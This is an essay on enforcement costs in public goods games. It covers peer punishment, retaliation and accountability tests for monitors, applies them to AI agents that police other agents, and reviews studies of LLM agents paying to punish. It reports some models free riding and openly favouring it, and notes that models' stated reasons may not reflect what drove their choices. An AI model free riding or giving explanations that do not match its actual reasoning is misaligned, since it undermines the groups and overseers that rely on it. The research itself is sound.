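# Who monitors the monitors: the cost of enforcement and the accountability of AI agents that police other agents

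## Why monitoring and punishing others is itself a shared cost

People who share a resource or a task usually have rules about it, and some of them break the rules. A monitor is an agent, human or artificial, that watches others for rule-breaking. Some monitors only report what they see, while others can also impose a sanction, a penalty such as a fine, a loss of points or removal from the system. Social scientists have studied monitoring and punishment among people for decades, largely through small games played for money. Researchers have recently begun to use the same methods to study groups of LLM agents, which are large language models that take actions, for instance in a game, a market or a business. Some developers have given one such agent the job of policing others.

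Monitoring creates two problems, whether the members of a group are people or programs. It takes time and resources from the member who does it but benefits everyone, so each member has an incentive to leave it to someone else. Any member who does take on the job gains power over the others, and somebody needs to check that power.

### The public goods game

Economists usually study the first difficulty with the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, whatever each of them put in. If every player starts with an endowment *y*, player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, there are *n* players and the multiplier is *r*, then

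payoff of player *i* = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *r* × (sum of all contributions) / *n*

which is what the player kept plus an equal share of the multiplied pot. The multiplier has to lie between 1 and *n*. A token in the pot then returns more than one token to the group as a whole, but less than one to the player who gave it. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, which amounts to a multiplier of 1.6.

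With those numbers, if all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens, grows to 128, and gives each player 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps his tokens, the pot holds 60, grows to 96, and gives each player 24. The three contributors end with 24, but the fourth still has his own 20 and ends with 44, which is 12 more than if he had contributed. He is a free rider, someone who enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Any player gains 12 tokens by keeping his 20 instead of contributing them, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing.

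After seeing who contributed what, each player may then spend tokens to punish another, and each token spent takes three from the target. The price differs between experiments. Fehr and Gächter made successive punishment points more expensive, and each point took a tenth of the target's income from the round. In this example, four tokens of punishment would bring the free rider from 44 down to 32, which is what he would have had by contributing. Five would bring him down to 29, so he would have earned more by contributing. The contributor who spends the five tokens drops from 24 to 19.

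If the group never meets again, that is the end of the matter, and nobody has gained. The punisher is 5 tokens poorer, the free rider 15 poorer, and the other two contributors still have 24. Players who care only about money would therefore never punish in a one-off meeting and, as Fehr and Gächter point out, the option to punish should then leave contributions exactly where they were. (People in their laboratory punished anyway, and contributions rose.)

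Repeated play changes the net benefit of punishing. Suppose the free rider expects to be punished again and so contributes in the second round, and nobody has to punish after that.

| | Round 1, after punishment | Round 2 | Total | Total if nobody had punished and he had kept free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 19 | 32 | 51 | 48 |
| Each other contributor | 24 | 32 | 56 | 48 |
| Free rider | 29 | 32 | 61 | 88 |

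Every contributor gains 8 tokens in the second round, earning 32 rather than 24, including the two who paid nothing towards the punishment. The punisher recovers the 5 tokens she spent and is 3 ahead, but after two rounds she is still the poorest of the four, poorer even than the man she punished. The two bystanders are second-order free riders because they contribute to the shared benefit but leave others to pay for punishing free riders.

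Contributing loses money whatever the others do, but punishing in the repeated version can leave the punisher better off, with 51 tokens instead of 48. A contributor who lets someone else punish gets 56, so each contributor would like the punishment to happen but would prefer that another carry it out. If all three wait, all three stay at 24 a round. If two punish without coordinating, they spend 10 tokens when 5 would have been enough.

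All of this depends on the free rider reforming because he expects the punisher to strike again. But a purely selfish punisher has no reason to strike in the last round if the players know it is the last. Fehr and Gächter built their experiments on this logic. Their players knew that each condition would last exactly ten rounds, and if everyone knows that all the players are rational and selfish, no one contributes or punishes in any round in equilibrium.

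A lone punisher also takes longer to recover her tokens in a larger group. With a hundred players and the same multiplier, a free rider who starts contributing adds only 0.32 tokens a round to each other player's earnings. The punisher must spend seven tokens to make his free riding unprofitable, so she would need 22 rounds to break even.

### Who pays for enforcement

The sociologist Pamela Oliver gave an early formal statement of the problem in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980). She was responding to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued in 1965 that self-interested people will not act for a common goal without a "selective incentive", a reward for those who join in or a penalty for those who do not. Olson had not asked why anyone would supply the incentive. Oliver argued that supplying it also "provides a public good" and so runs into the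 same free-rider problem. She credited Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer with making this point in 1970, but thought they went too far in using it to dismiss selective incentives altogether. Punishing has different costs and benefits from contributing, so it can be rational to punish even where it is not rational to contribute.

Her condition is that the punisher must expect to gain more than punishing costs. In the four-player example, punishing costs 5 tokens, and the punisher gains 8 for each round in which the free rider stays reformed. With one round left, punishing is worth it if the chance of reform is better than five in eight. With ten rounds left and a reform that lasts, the chance only has to be better than one in sixteen.

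The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi made this point in the title of a 1986 paper, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. In *Punishing Free-riders*, Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) wrote that the punisher bears the cost, while all members share equally in the cooperation that results. They also argued that the shared benefit is larger than it looks, because many people contribute if they expect others to, and the threat of punishment reassures them that others will. This effect is separate from any fear of being punished themselves.

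Oliver also observed that rewards cost more as cooperation spreads, because more people earn them, while penalties cost less, because fewer people incur them. If everyone complies, the enforcer bears only the cost of the threat. Penalties can therefore cost little to apply for a rule that nearly everyone has to follow, but Oliver also counts the cost of detecting violators, which remains even when nobody breaks the rule. The worked example leaves this cost out because a computer shows every player exactly what the others gave. In most real settings, someone has to check for violations even when there are none.

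According to Oliver, the cost of enforcement tends to make it come in waves. Suppose that a group gets the full benefit when nine members in ten comply. Once compliance passes that level, pursuing the remaining members takes more effort than it is worth, and the enforcer stops. More people then defect until the benefit is in danger and enforcement is worthwhile again. She saw this pattern in policing and in the immunisation of schoolchildren. Members who are punished may also lose interest in helping the group or retaliate against the punisher, which adds to the cost of punishing.

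Groups organise the work in two main ways. In peer punishment, individual members penalise each other at their own expense, as in the worked example. In central punishment, one enforcer acts for the group, usually paid from a common fund that all members contribute to, so some of the literature calls it pool punishment. If the four players hired an enforcer for the same five tokens, each would pay 1.25, and nobody would have to volunteer or guess whether someone else would.

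The fund does not remove the problem as long as paying into it is voluntary, because a member who keeps his 1.25 tokens gets the same protection as those who pay. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, observe that a sanctioning system "itself is a common good which can be exploited". A group can prevent this by having the enforcer fine members who do not pay for enforcement as well as those who do not contribute to the pot. That may well solve the funding problem, but it also leaves one party with the power to fine everyone.

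### Who checks the monitor

The rules of the game allow players to punish someone who has committed no offence. The same five tokens that bring a free rider from 44 to 29 would bring an honest contributor from 32 to 17. The discussion so far has assumed that the punisher sees accurately and aims at the right person, but a monitor might make mistakes, take sides, or use the penalty for its own purposes. Victims can at least retaliate against a peer, but usually not against a central enforcer.

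Who will pay for monitoring and who will check the monitor are separate questions. A compulsory levy can fund an enforcer generously without making it accountable to anyone, and a watchdog with strict rules of conduct may have no budget.

Each question leads to a regress. If members shirk the cost of punishing, the group can punish those who do not punish. But that is costly too, so somebody has to punish those who shirk it, and so on. Shinada and Yamagishi report an argument from evolutionary theorists that the cost gets smaller at each level, until it is small enough for someone to bear and cooperation becomes stable at every level below. The worked example shows one way this could happen. A bystander saves 5 tokens by not punishing. To make that unprofitable, someone must spend 2 tokens to take 6 from him. A member who shirks that duty saves 2, and someone can deter her by spending 1 to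 take 3. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a rule of this kind in the 1980s.

The argument requires someone to see who failed to punish, which is harder than seeing who failed to contribute. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, players learned what each of the others had contributed but never who had punished whom, so they could not identify second-order free riders. Identifying them is even harder when everyone contributes, because members who would punish a free rider then behave the same way as members who would not.

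The second regress is the older one. If a monitor needs watching, so does whoever watches it. Juvenal's "quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("who will guard the guards themselves?") is about a husband who locks up his wife, only for her to begin her affairs with the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made the question the subject of his Nobel lecture in 2007. This problem does not obviously shrink from one level to the next, because a monitor set over other monitors probably has more power than they do.

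### What it means for a monitor to be accountable

People often say that monitors should be "accountable", but they use the word loosely. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, writing about the European Union, thought it had become a container for good intentions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he proposed a narrow definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

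Publishing records does not by itself make an actor accountable under Bovens's definition, because no particular body is obliged to examine them. The actor must also face a possible sanction after explaining its conduct, though the forum need not ever impose one. The consequences may come from elsewhere. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish an agency themselves, but they can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, incentives and laws direct conduct in advance, whereas an actor gives account afterwards. An operator who writes careful instructions for an AI monitor controls it in this sense, but has not yet made it accountable for anything it does.

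In Bovens's description of parliamentary government, civil servants answer to a minister, the minister answers to parliament, and members of parliament answer, in a sense, to the voters at elections. Everyone in the middle is both an actor, who gives account, and a forum, which receives it. The chain of monitors ends with the voters, who answer to nobody and for whom the others are supposed to be working. One difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which a decision passes through so many committees and desks that an outsider cannot tell who made it. The forum can then hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or try to work out what each person did.

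For a particular monitor, human or artificial, the definition reduces to four questions. Each is based on part of Bovens's account, though the list is not his own.

1. Must the monitor give reasons for its decisions? This is the obligation to explain and justify.
2. Can the accused appeal? An appeal brings the decision before a forum that can question it and judge it.
3. Can anyone overrule the monitor? Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences.
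4. Can anyone remove it? His example is a parliament that calls for a minister's resignation.

A monitor can pass some of these tests and fail others. In many countries, judges must give reasons and higher courts can reverse their judgments, but judges are deliberately hard to remove, because a judge who feared dismissal might decide cases to avoid it. Appeal and overruling can also exist without each other. An ombudsman may agree with a complaint but have no power to change the decision, while a superior may reverse a decision that nobody has appealed.

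The fourth test works somewhat differently for software. Bovens had in mind officials, who have careers and reputations to lose, so the prospect of removal gives them a reason to behave well. It is much less clear that an AI monitor has anything similar to lose. Switching it off still stops the harm, but deterrence may have to target the people who built it or put it in charge.

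## People who can punish, and be punished in return

People readily pay to punish someone they will not meet again, though selfish players never would. In Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, the option to punish roughly tripled contributions in groups whose members changed every round, and more than doubled them in groups that stayed together. The further a player's contribution fell below what the rest of the group gave, the more the others punished him.

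Random regrouping leaves some chance of meeting the same person again, so a punisher might still hope to profit from a free rider's reform. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) formed new groups every round and told players they would never meet anyone twice. Contributions fell over six rounds without punishment and rose over six rounds with it. Only strangers could benefit from a free rider's reform, which is why the title calls the punishment "altruistic".

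### Whether the gains cover the costs

Higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group better off, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In the worked example, five tokens spent on punishment left the group 20 tokens poorer. In a 2012 working paper, Engelmann and Nikiforakis list several experiments in which groups often earned less with peer punishment than without it, including both of Fehr and Gächter's.

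Gächter, Renner and Sefton answered this objection in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). They noted that earnings in the earlier experiments tended to rise from round to round, as cooperation spread and players had less to punish, so the experiments may have stopped too soon. When they kept groups together for 50 rounds, the groups that could punish contributed more and earned more than those that could not. *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, by Bryner, quotes Gächter as saying that "punishment just works as a threat". Free riders know that punishers are present, so punishers rarely have to act, which is Oliver's point about penalties.

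Discover reported a massive drop in average earnings in round 50, the last round, when players could free ride or punish without fear of later consequences. Gächter replied that the end of an experiment is not much like real life, which seems fair, since few real groups know exactly when they will break up. The more serious limitation is that the players had only a restricted set of ways to punish, as Engelmann and Nikiforakis pointed out. Outside the laboratory, a person who has just lost money to a punisher can usually retaliate.

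### Punishing people who contributed

Even without an opportunity for open revenge, people can punish the wrong targets. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran public goods games with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some of the 16 groups, this antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. Places with weak norms of civic cooperation tended to have more antisocial punishment.

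Some people pay to punish a person who has just put money into the common pot. Researchers have often interpreted this antisocial punishment as blind revenge. A free rider who loses tokens cannot see who took them, so he may guess that it was one of the generous members of the group and punish one of them in the next round.

### Answering punishment with punishment

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested retaliation directly by adding a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's original game, again played in groups of four. After the punishment stage, each player learned who had punished him and how severely, and could then punish those people back. Only players who had been punished could act in the third stage, so nobody could avoid retaliation by waiting until the end to punish.

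Each point still took a tenth of the target's income, and punishers paid the same prices as in the original game, which were 1 token for one point, 6 for four and 30 for ten. Of the 84 students who took part, 60 played ten rounds with counter-punishment and ten with no punishment. The other 24 were in control sessions, where players could punish but could not punish back.

Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, compare with the original as follows.

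| | No punishment | With punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, no retaliation (Fehr and Gächter) | 3.7 | 11.5 | about 12 |
| Changing groups, retaliation possible (Nikiforakis) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Fixed groups, no retaliation (Fehr and Gächter) | 7.5 | 17 | 18.2 |
| Fixed groups, retaliation possible (Nikiforakis) | 3.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

(For the 5.0 and the 3.2, the table uses the mean of the session and group averages in the 2004 paper. The paper's own overall figures, 3.77 and 2.71, do not match those averages. This matters for the changing groups, where Nikiforakis describes the increase as 5 per cent and his session averages imply about 40.)

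Either way, retaliation took away most of the benefit. In changing groups, the option to punish raised contributions in two sessions and lowered them in the third. All six fixed groups contributed more with punishment than without, but their contributions fell from roughly 12 tokens to about 3, and in the last round more than half the players gave nothing. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, more than four in five gave everything in the last round. Because the two studies used different students in different countries, Nikiforakis also ran control sessions that ruled out retaliation. Players there averaged 10.4 tokens in changing groups and 14.8 in fixed ones. Each control had only twelve players, but the results suggest that students at his university responded to punishment without retaliation much as Fehr and Gächter's had.

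Groups also earned less than they did without punishment, in nine out of ten rounds when membership changed and in six out of ten when it was fixed. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), draws the same conclusions about cooperation and earnings.

### How a cascade runs

In the worked example, the three contributors have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. One contributor gives him two punishment points, which costs her 2 tokens and takes 8.8 from him. If he gives her two points in return, he pays 2 tokens and she loses another 4.8. She finishes the round with 17.2 tokens, less than the 20 she would have had if nobody had contributed. He finishes with 33.2, still slightly more than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. His retaliation raises her cost of punishing him from 2 tokens to 6.8.

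Players in Nikiforakis's experiment retaliated against 25 per cent of punishments in changing groups and 30 per cent in fixed ones. In the fixed groups, 85 per cent of the retaliation was at least as harsh as the punishment that provoked it, and players could not tell in advance who would retaliate. This risk seems to have deterred many of them from punishing. They punished significantly less often than Fehr and Gächter's players, though they had far more free riding to punish. In the fixed groups, effort rose sharply between rounds three and five, and then most of the contributors gave up.

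The punishment that remained was also less effective. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, 89 per cent of players contributed more after being punished, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In Nikiforakis's fixed groups, only 30 per cent did, by an average of 3.6 tokens. The average punishment in his groups was somewhat harsher, so gentler punishment cannot explain the difference. He suggested that free riders had noticed how few people were willing to punish, and so saw no need to contribute more even when they were punished.

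These figures give a rough estimate of a punisher's return, assuming the punished player keeps contributing more. Every extra token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to the punisher. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, a two-point punishment brought her about 1.6 tokens a round on average, so it repaid its cost of 2 tokens almost at once. In Nikiforakis's game, the same punishment brought her about 0.4 tokens a round. Allowing for a 30 per cent risk of equal retaliation, it cost about 3.4 tokens, which would have taken her eight rounds of a ten-round game to recover.

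Once punishing no longer seems worthwhile, contributors can respond only by contributing less themselves. In one fixed group, three players gave the full 20 tokens for most of the game while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three punished little, and from round seven they cut their own contributions substantially. In the last round the group contributed almost nothing. In another group, one player spent most of his money on 77 points of punishment but failed to raise cooperation, and by the end he too was contributing less. The group that came closest to keeping up its contributions had four members who had given similar amounts from the start, so they had little to disagree about.

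Cooperation can therefore collapse with little actual revenge. A few people retaliate, others see the risk and stop punishing, free riders learn that they are safe, and the remaining contributors stop giving. Nikiforakis thought many groups would need a formal, independent enforcer to stop this, which is the argument for central punishment.

Emotions probably explain why people retaliate when it earns them nothing. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger, which earlier studies had identified as a motive for punishing free riders, also moves the people they punish to strike back. Guilt reduced the desire to retaliate and made people more cooperative afterwards. Punishment therefore works better on people who already partly accept that they did something wrong than on hardened free riders.

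### Punishing those who fail to punish

Some theorists have proposed punishing people who fail to punish as a remedy for second-order free riding, but players in Nikiforakis's game could not do this. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) tested whether this remedy was stronger than revenge in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*. They had 120 students in Rennes play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with Fehr and Gächter's schedule of prices. Six groups played each of the game's five versions.

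| Version | Turns to punish in each round | What players learn between turns |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | (no second turn) |
| Revenge Only | 2 | Who punished them |
| No Revenge | 2 | Who punished the others |
| Full Information | 2 | Who punished whom |
| Six-Stage | 5 | Who punished whom, in every earlier turn |

Under No Revenge, a player can see when a group member failed to punish a free rider and can punish that member, but she can only guess who punished her. Under Revenge Only, she knows who punished her but cannot tell whether anyone else did their share of the punishing.

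Players punished people who had failed to punish, and contributions rose somewhat. They also took revenge, which lowered contributions by more. When players could see everything and had a second turn, they contributed and earned less than with a single turn. With five turns the outcome was worse still, and players on average earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

Part of that last result may come from the prices. Each additional point in a turn cost more than the one before, so spreading punishment over several turns made it cheaper. Ten points, enough to wipe out everything the target had earned, cost 30 tokens in a single turn but only 10 if a player assigned two points in each of five turns. Extra turns therefore gave players more chances for revenge and also made revenge much cheaper. Nikiforakis avoided this problem by charging for points cumulatively across the two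 stages. The problem does not affect comparisons between the three versions with two turns, where prices were the same and only the information differed.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues in which contributions and earnings rose when players had a second turn to punish. Players saw how much of each other's recent punishment had gone to high, average and low contributors, but not which individuals had received it, so they could not take revenge. The heaviest second-turn punishment fell on people who had punished high contributors, and deterring them seems to account for the improvement. But players who had punished free riders also received more punishment than players who had not.

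This result is a problem for the argument that enforcement gets cheaper at each level. That argument depends on people penalising those who shirk their duty to punish, but in this experiment they penalised those who had punished.

### Feuds, and the effort to avoid them

When the number of turns is fixed, everyone knows when the last chance for revenge will come. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let the number of stages depend on what the players did. They placed very few restrictions on who could punish whom or when, so two players could have a long feud if they wanted one.

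Players recognised the danger of feuds and mostly chose strategies that prevented them. Engelmann and Nikiforakis saw similar behaviour in their later experiment, where free riders received significantly less punishment at the first opportunity when they could retaliate. The strongest evidence of prolonged punishment is still the five-turn game in Rennes, with its discounted prices, but average earnings there cannot show how much of the damage came from long feuds between particular players and how much from punishment scattered around the group.

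Restraint prevents feuds but gives up some of the benefit of punishment, because free riders who expect others to avoid a quarrel have less reason to contribute. Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found that peer punishment benefits groups over a long horizon. Engelmann and Nikiforakis tested whether this still held when players could avenge punishment. Earnings were no higher than in groups with no punishment, both on average and in the median group, so a few ruinous feuds do not explain the result. The long-run benefits of punishment apparently depend on the punisher being safe from retaliation.

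More thought by each player does not seem to help much. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), 336 participants played either alone or in teams of three that discussed each decision. When players could counter-punish, punishment had a modest effect in both cases. Discussion across the whole group may help more. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016), players had permanent identification numbers, so everyone could follow everyone else's conduct over time. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could communicate, and it made no difference whether they could also retaliate.

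### When punishment raises or lowers group earnings

Each of these experiments changed one or two features of the game and held the rest fixed. One had ten rounds and another 50, one kept groups together and another mixed them, and nobody could say which of the differences mattered most. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and played for between 1 and 30 rounds. The price of punishing varied, and each token spent on it took between one and four tokens from the player punished. Some groups could chat, and some could pay to reward each other.

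The 7,100 participants, recruited online, played in 360 conditions. Each game with punishment was paired with one that was identical except that nobody could punish. The researchers looked for patterns in a first wave of games. To check whether the patterns held, they ran a second wave with 20 new pairs, chosen at random and registered in advance, and repeated each condition 8 to 12 times.

To compare such different games, they put each group's earnings on a common scale:

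normalised efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

A group scores 0 if nobody contributes or punishes, and 1 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. In the four-player example, with three contributors and one free rider, the group earns 116 tokens and scores 0.75. After one contributor spends 5 tokens on punishment, the group has 96 tokens left and scores 0.33.

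In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, and in the second from 74 to 82 per cent. On average, however, it lowered earnings. Normalised efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second fall was just short of conventional statistical significance. The effect on efficiency varied widely between conditions. In the second wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst condition and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best.

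Those extremes are probably exaggerated. Each of the 20 estimates compares about ten groups that could punish with about ten that could not, so the highest and lowest will partly reflect chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between conditions account for only about 37 per cent of the variation in measured effects. Their better evidence for real differences is that the effects were partly predictable. They trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to forecast earnings with punishment in the second, based on the features of each game and what the group earned without punishment. The model accounted for 53 per cent of the variation. The average forecast of 53 academics accounted for 2 per cent and that of 500 members of the public for 5 per cent, and none of the 553 individuals beat the model.

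Only six of the "experts" had published on public goods games, and the rest came from a general pool of social scientists. The margin between the model and the experts is uncertain because there were only 20 games to forecast. Still, after a quarter of a century of research on punishment, these academics were no better than the public at predicting when it would help.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers scrambled them one at a time and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Scrambling whether players could communicate raised the error by 60 per cent, over three times as much as any other feature. Communication consistently made punishment more beneficial. The researchers think talking may let a group agree on what deserves punishment and who should do it, which would reduce arbitrary punishment and duplicated effort. The option to reward others also helped consistently,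 though it mattered much less for the forecasts.

The effects of other features depended on the rest of the game. The second most important feature was whether tokens started in each player's own account or in a common pot from which players could withdraw them, though the money at stake was the same either way. Starting the tokens in the pot made punishment more beneficial when players could withdraw any amount, and less beneficial when they had to take all or nothing. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for this.

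Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if the players could communicate, and the advantage was smaller if they could see each other's earnings. This complicates the reply by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, which relied on time alone, but does not refute it, because they used 50 rounds and no game here went beyond 30.

The damage a punisher could do per token spent, which earlier researchers had studied at length, made almost no difference to the forecasts. This may mean context matters more than the terms of punishment, but Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have picked up quirks of the first wave. Their participants also came from two online platforms, so the study provides little evidence about the differences between societies that Herrmann and colleagues found. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science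 research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warned of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" and advised policymakers to run experiments in their own setting.

The study is also a weaker test of retaliation than its size suggests. Only some groups could see who had punished them, and this feature was not among the six that the researchers singled out as the best predictors. But none of the games had a separate turn for answering a punishment, so players who wanted revenge had to wait for the next round, which the shortest games did not have.

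## Language models that can pay to punish

Researchers have begun to let LLM agents spend some of their own tokens to penalise a free rider, as Fehr and Gächter did with their students. Nobody knows whether losing tokens matters to these agents at all. The experiments can show only whether agents spend the tokens, which members they penalise, and whether anyone contributes more afterwards.

### Choosing whether to join a group that punishes

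Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between two groups. In the new version, seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins either a group whose members can reward and punish each other or a group where nobody can. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to pay into its own group's pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the members share it. Agents in the sanctioning group can spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions and keep the rest. One token either adds one to another member's earnings or takes three away. (The reported payoffs imply that agents in the other group got the extra 20 tokens too, so joining the sanctioning group brought no bonus.)

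The agents could not talk, and their identification numbers changed every round. An agent could punish a member for its latest contribution but could not recognise that member in the next round.

If all seven join the sanctioning group, a free rider gains about 15 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. If the other six each spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 18. Shared enforcement therefore takes few tokens from each member, though each still saves one by not punishing.

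| | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishment tokens per reward token | Punishment tokens per agent per round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | under 0.1 |
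| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

The last column uses the payoffs to estimate how much agents punished, because the ratio of punishment to reward does not show the amount of either. Without punishment, agents would earn 40 tokens a round plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token of punishment destroys four, so the shortfall from those earnings shows roughly how much punishment there was.

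People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. A reward costs the giver as much as a punishment, so this doesn't show that the models were unwilling to pay for enforcement. Llama-3.3-70B's ratio implies that its agents spent most of their sanctioning tokens on rewards in a typical round. When everyone rewards everyone, the tokens largely come back to the agents who gave them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wondered whether such models respond to deterrence or simply favour positive interactions.

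Some models also punished a lot. With o3-mini at high effort, agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. People did equally badly in the five-turn game in Rennes. The o3-mini and o1-preview figures each come from a single run because these models were expensive to use. The other models had five runs each.

The paper's title attributes free riding to reasoning, meaning the training that leads models such as o1 and o3-mini to work through a problem at length before answering. The two o1 models did free ride. On average, o1-mini contributed a quarter or less of its tokens in 69 per cent of its decisions, and its groups' contributions fell towards zero. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose, and at medium effort it always joined the sanctioning group and never contributed a quarter or less. The reasoning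 models also differ from the others in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and the runs took place between January and March 2025. Later studies of other models are more about contributing than punishing. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports that in a benchmark called CoopEval, every model tested defected in every social dilemma when no formal mechanism was in place. The benchmark's four mechanisms did not include paid punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Affonso that compared 25 models across 38 games. Their cooperation rates varied forty-eight-fold, so one model's result is a poor guide to how another will behave.

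### The reasons the agents gave

Each agent had to explain every decision, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into 15 types. Among explanations of how much to contribute, 92 per cent of those from the models whose cooperation grew over time cited cooperation, compared with 28 per cent of those from o1-mini. Free riding was openly favoured in 28 per cent of o1-mini's explanations and in almost none of the other models'.

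When choosing a group, both kinds of model gave maximising their earnings as the reason about 94 per cent of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, explained that it contributed all its tokens to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is a mistake, because in a group of seven an agent gets back only 0.23 for each token it contributes. The explanation also mentions possible rewards from other members, which is a better reason to contribute. Still, some of the cooperation seems to come with a misreading of the game, and an agent that corrected it might contribute less.

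o1-mini got the arithmetic right when it contributed nothing in the group without sanctions, which had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation", but it could have joined the group that had one. Its explanations for staying out often cited risk (37 per cent) or a wish to keep things simple (27 per cent), reasons that the cooperative models rarely gave. In single runs, it joined the sanctioning group more often when punishment was weak and less often when punishing cost three times as much.

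The cooperative models cited fear of retaliation in 31 per cent of their explanations for how they assigned rewards and punishments, even though the reshuffled numbers made personal revenge impossible. They may have carried this idea over from human accounts of punishment. But such explanations are weak evidence of what produced a decision, because a model can generate a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice. They are better evidence of which considerations a model can raise when asked.

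### Punishment that does not raise contributions

Punishment is worthwhile only if its targets behave differently in later rounds. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found little sign that punished models did so.

Teo uses level-k theory, which describes players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. In one standard game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks without strategy, say 50. A level-1 player assumes that the others are at level 0 and picks 33, and a level-2 player picks 22. People who play a game repeatedly tend to revise their expectations, but Teo argues that his models are "static" players, which keep applying a response they learned in training for that kind of game.

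Teo's public goods game had the same group size, stakes and number of rounds as Fehr and Gächter's. When he told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the others would give on average, it adjusted its own contribution about as much as people do. But when models played actual rounds, their contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, whereas people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round. When he told the model it was the final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings he tried.

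He then let agents take three tokens from another player at a cost of one.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed | The same, in round 1 only | Correlation between punishment received and given next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
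| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

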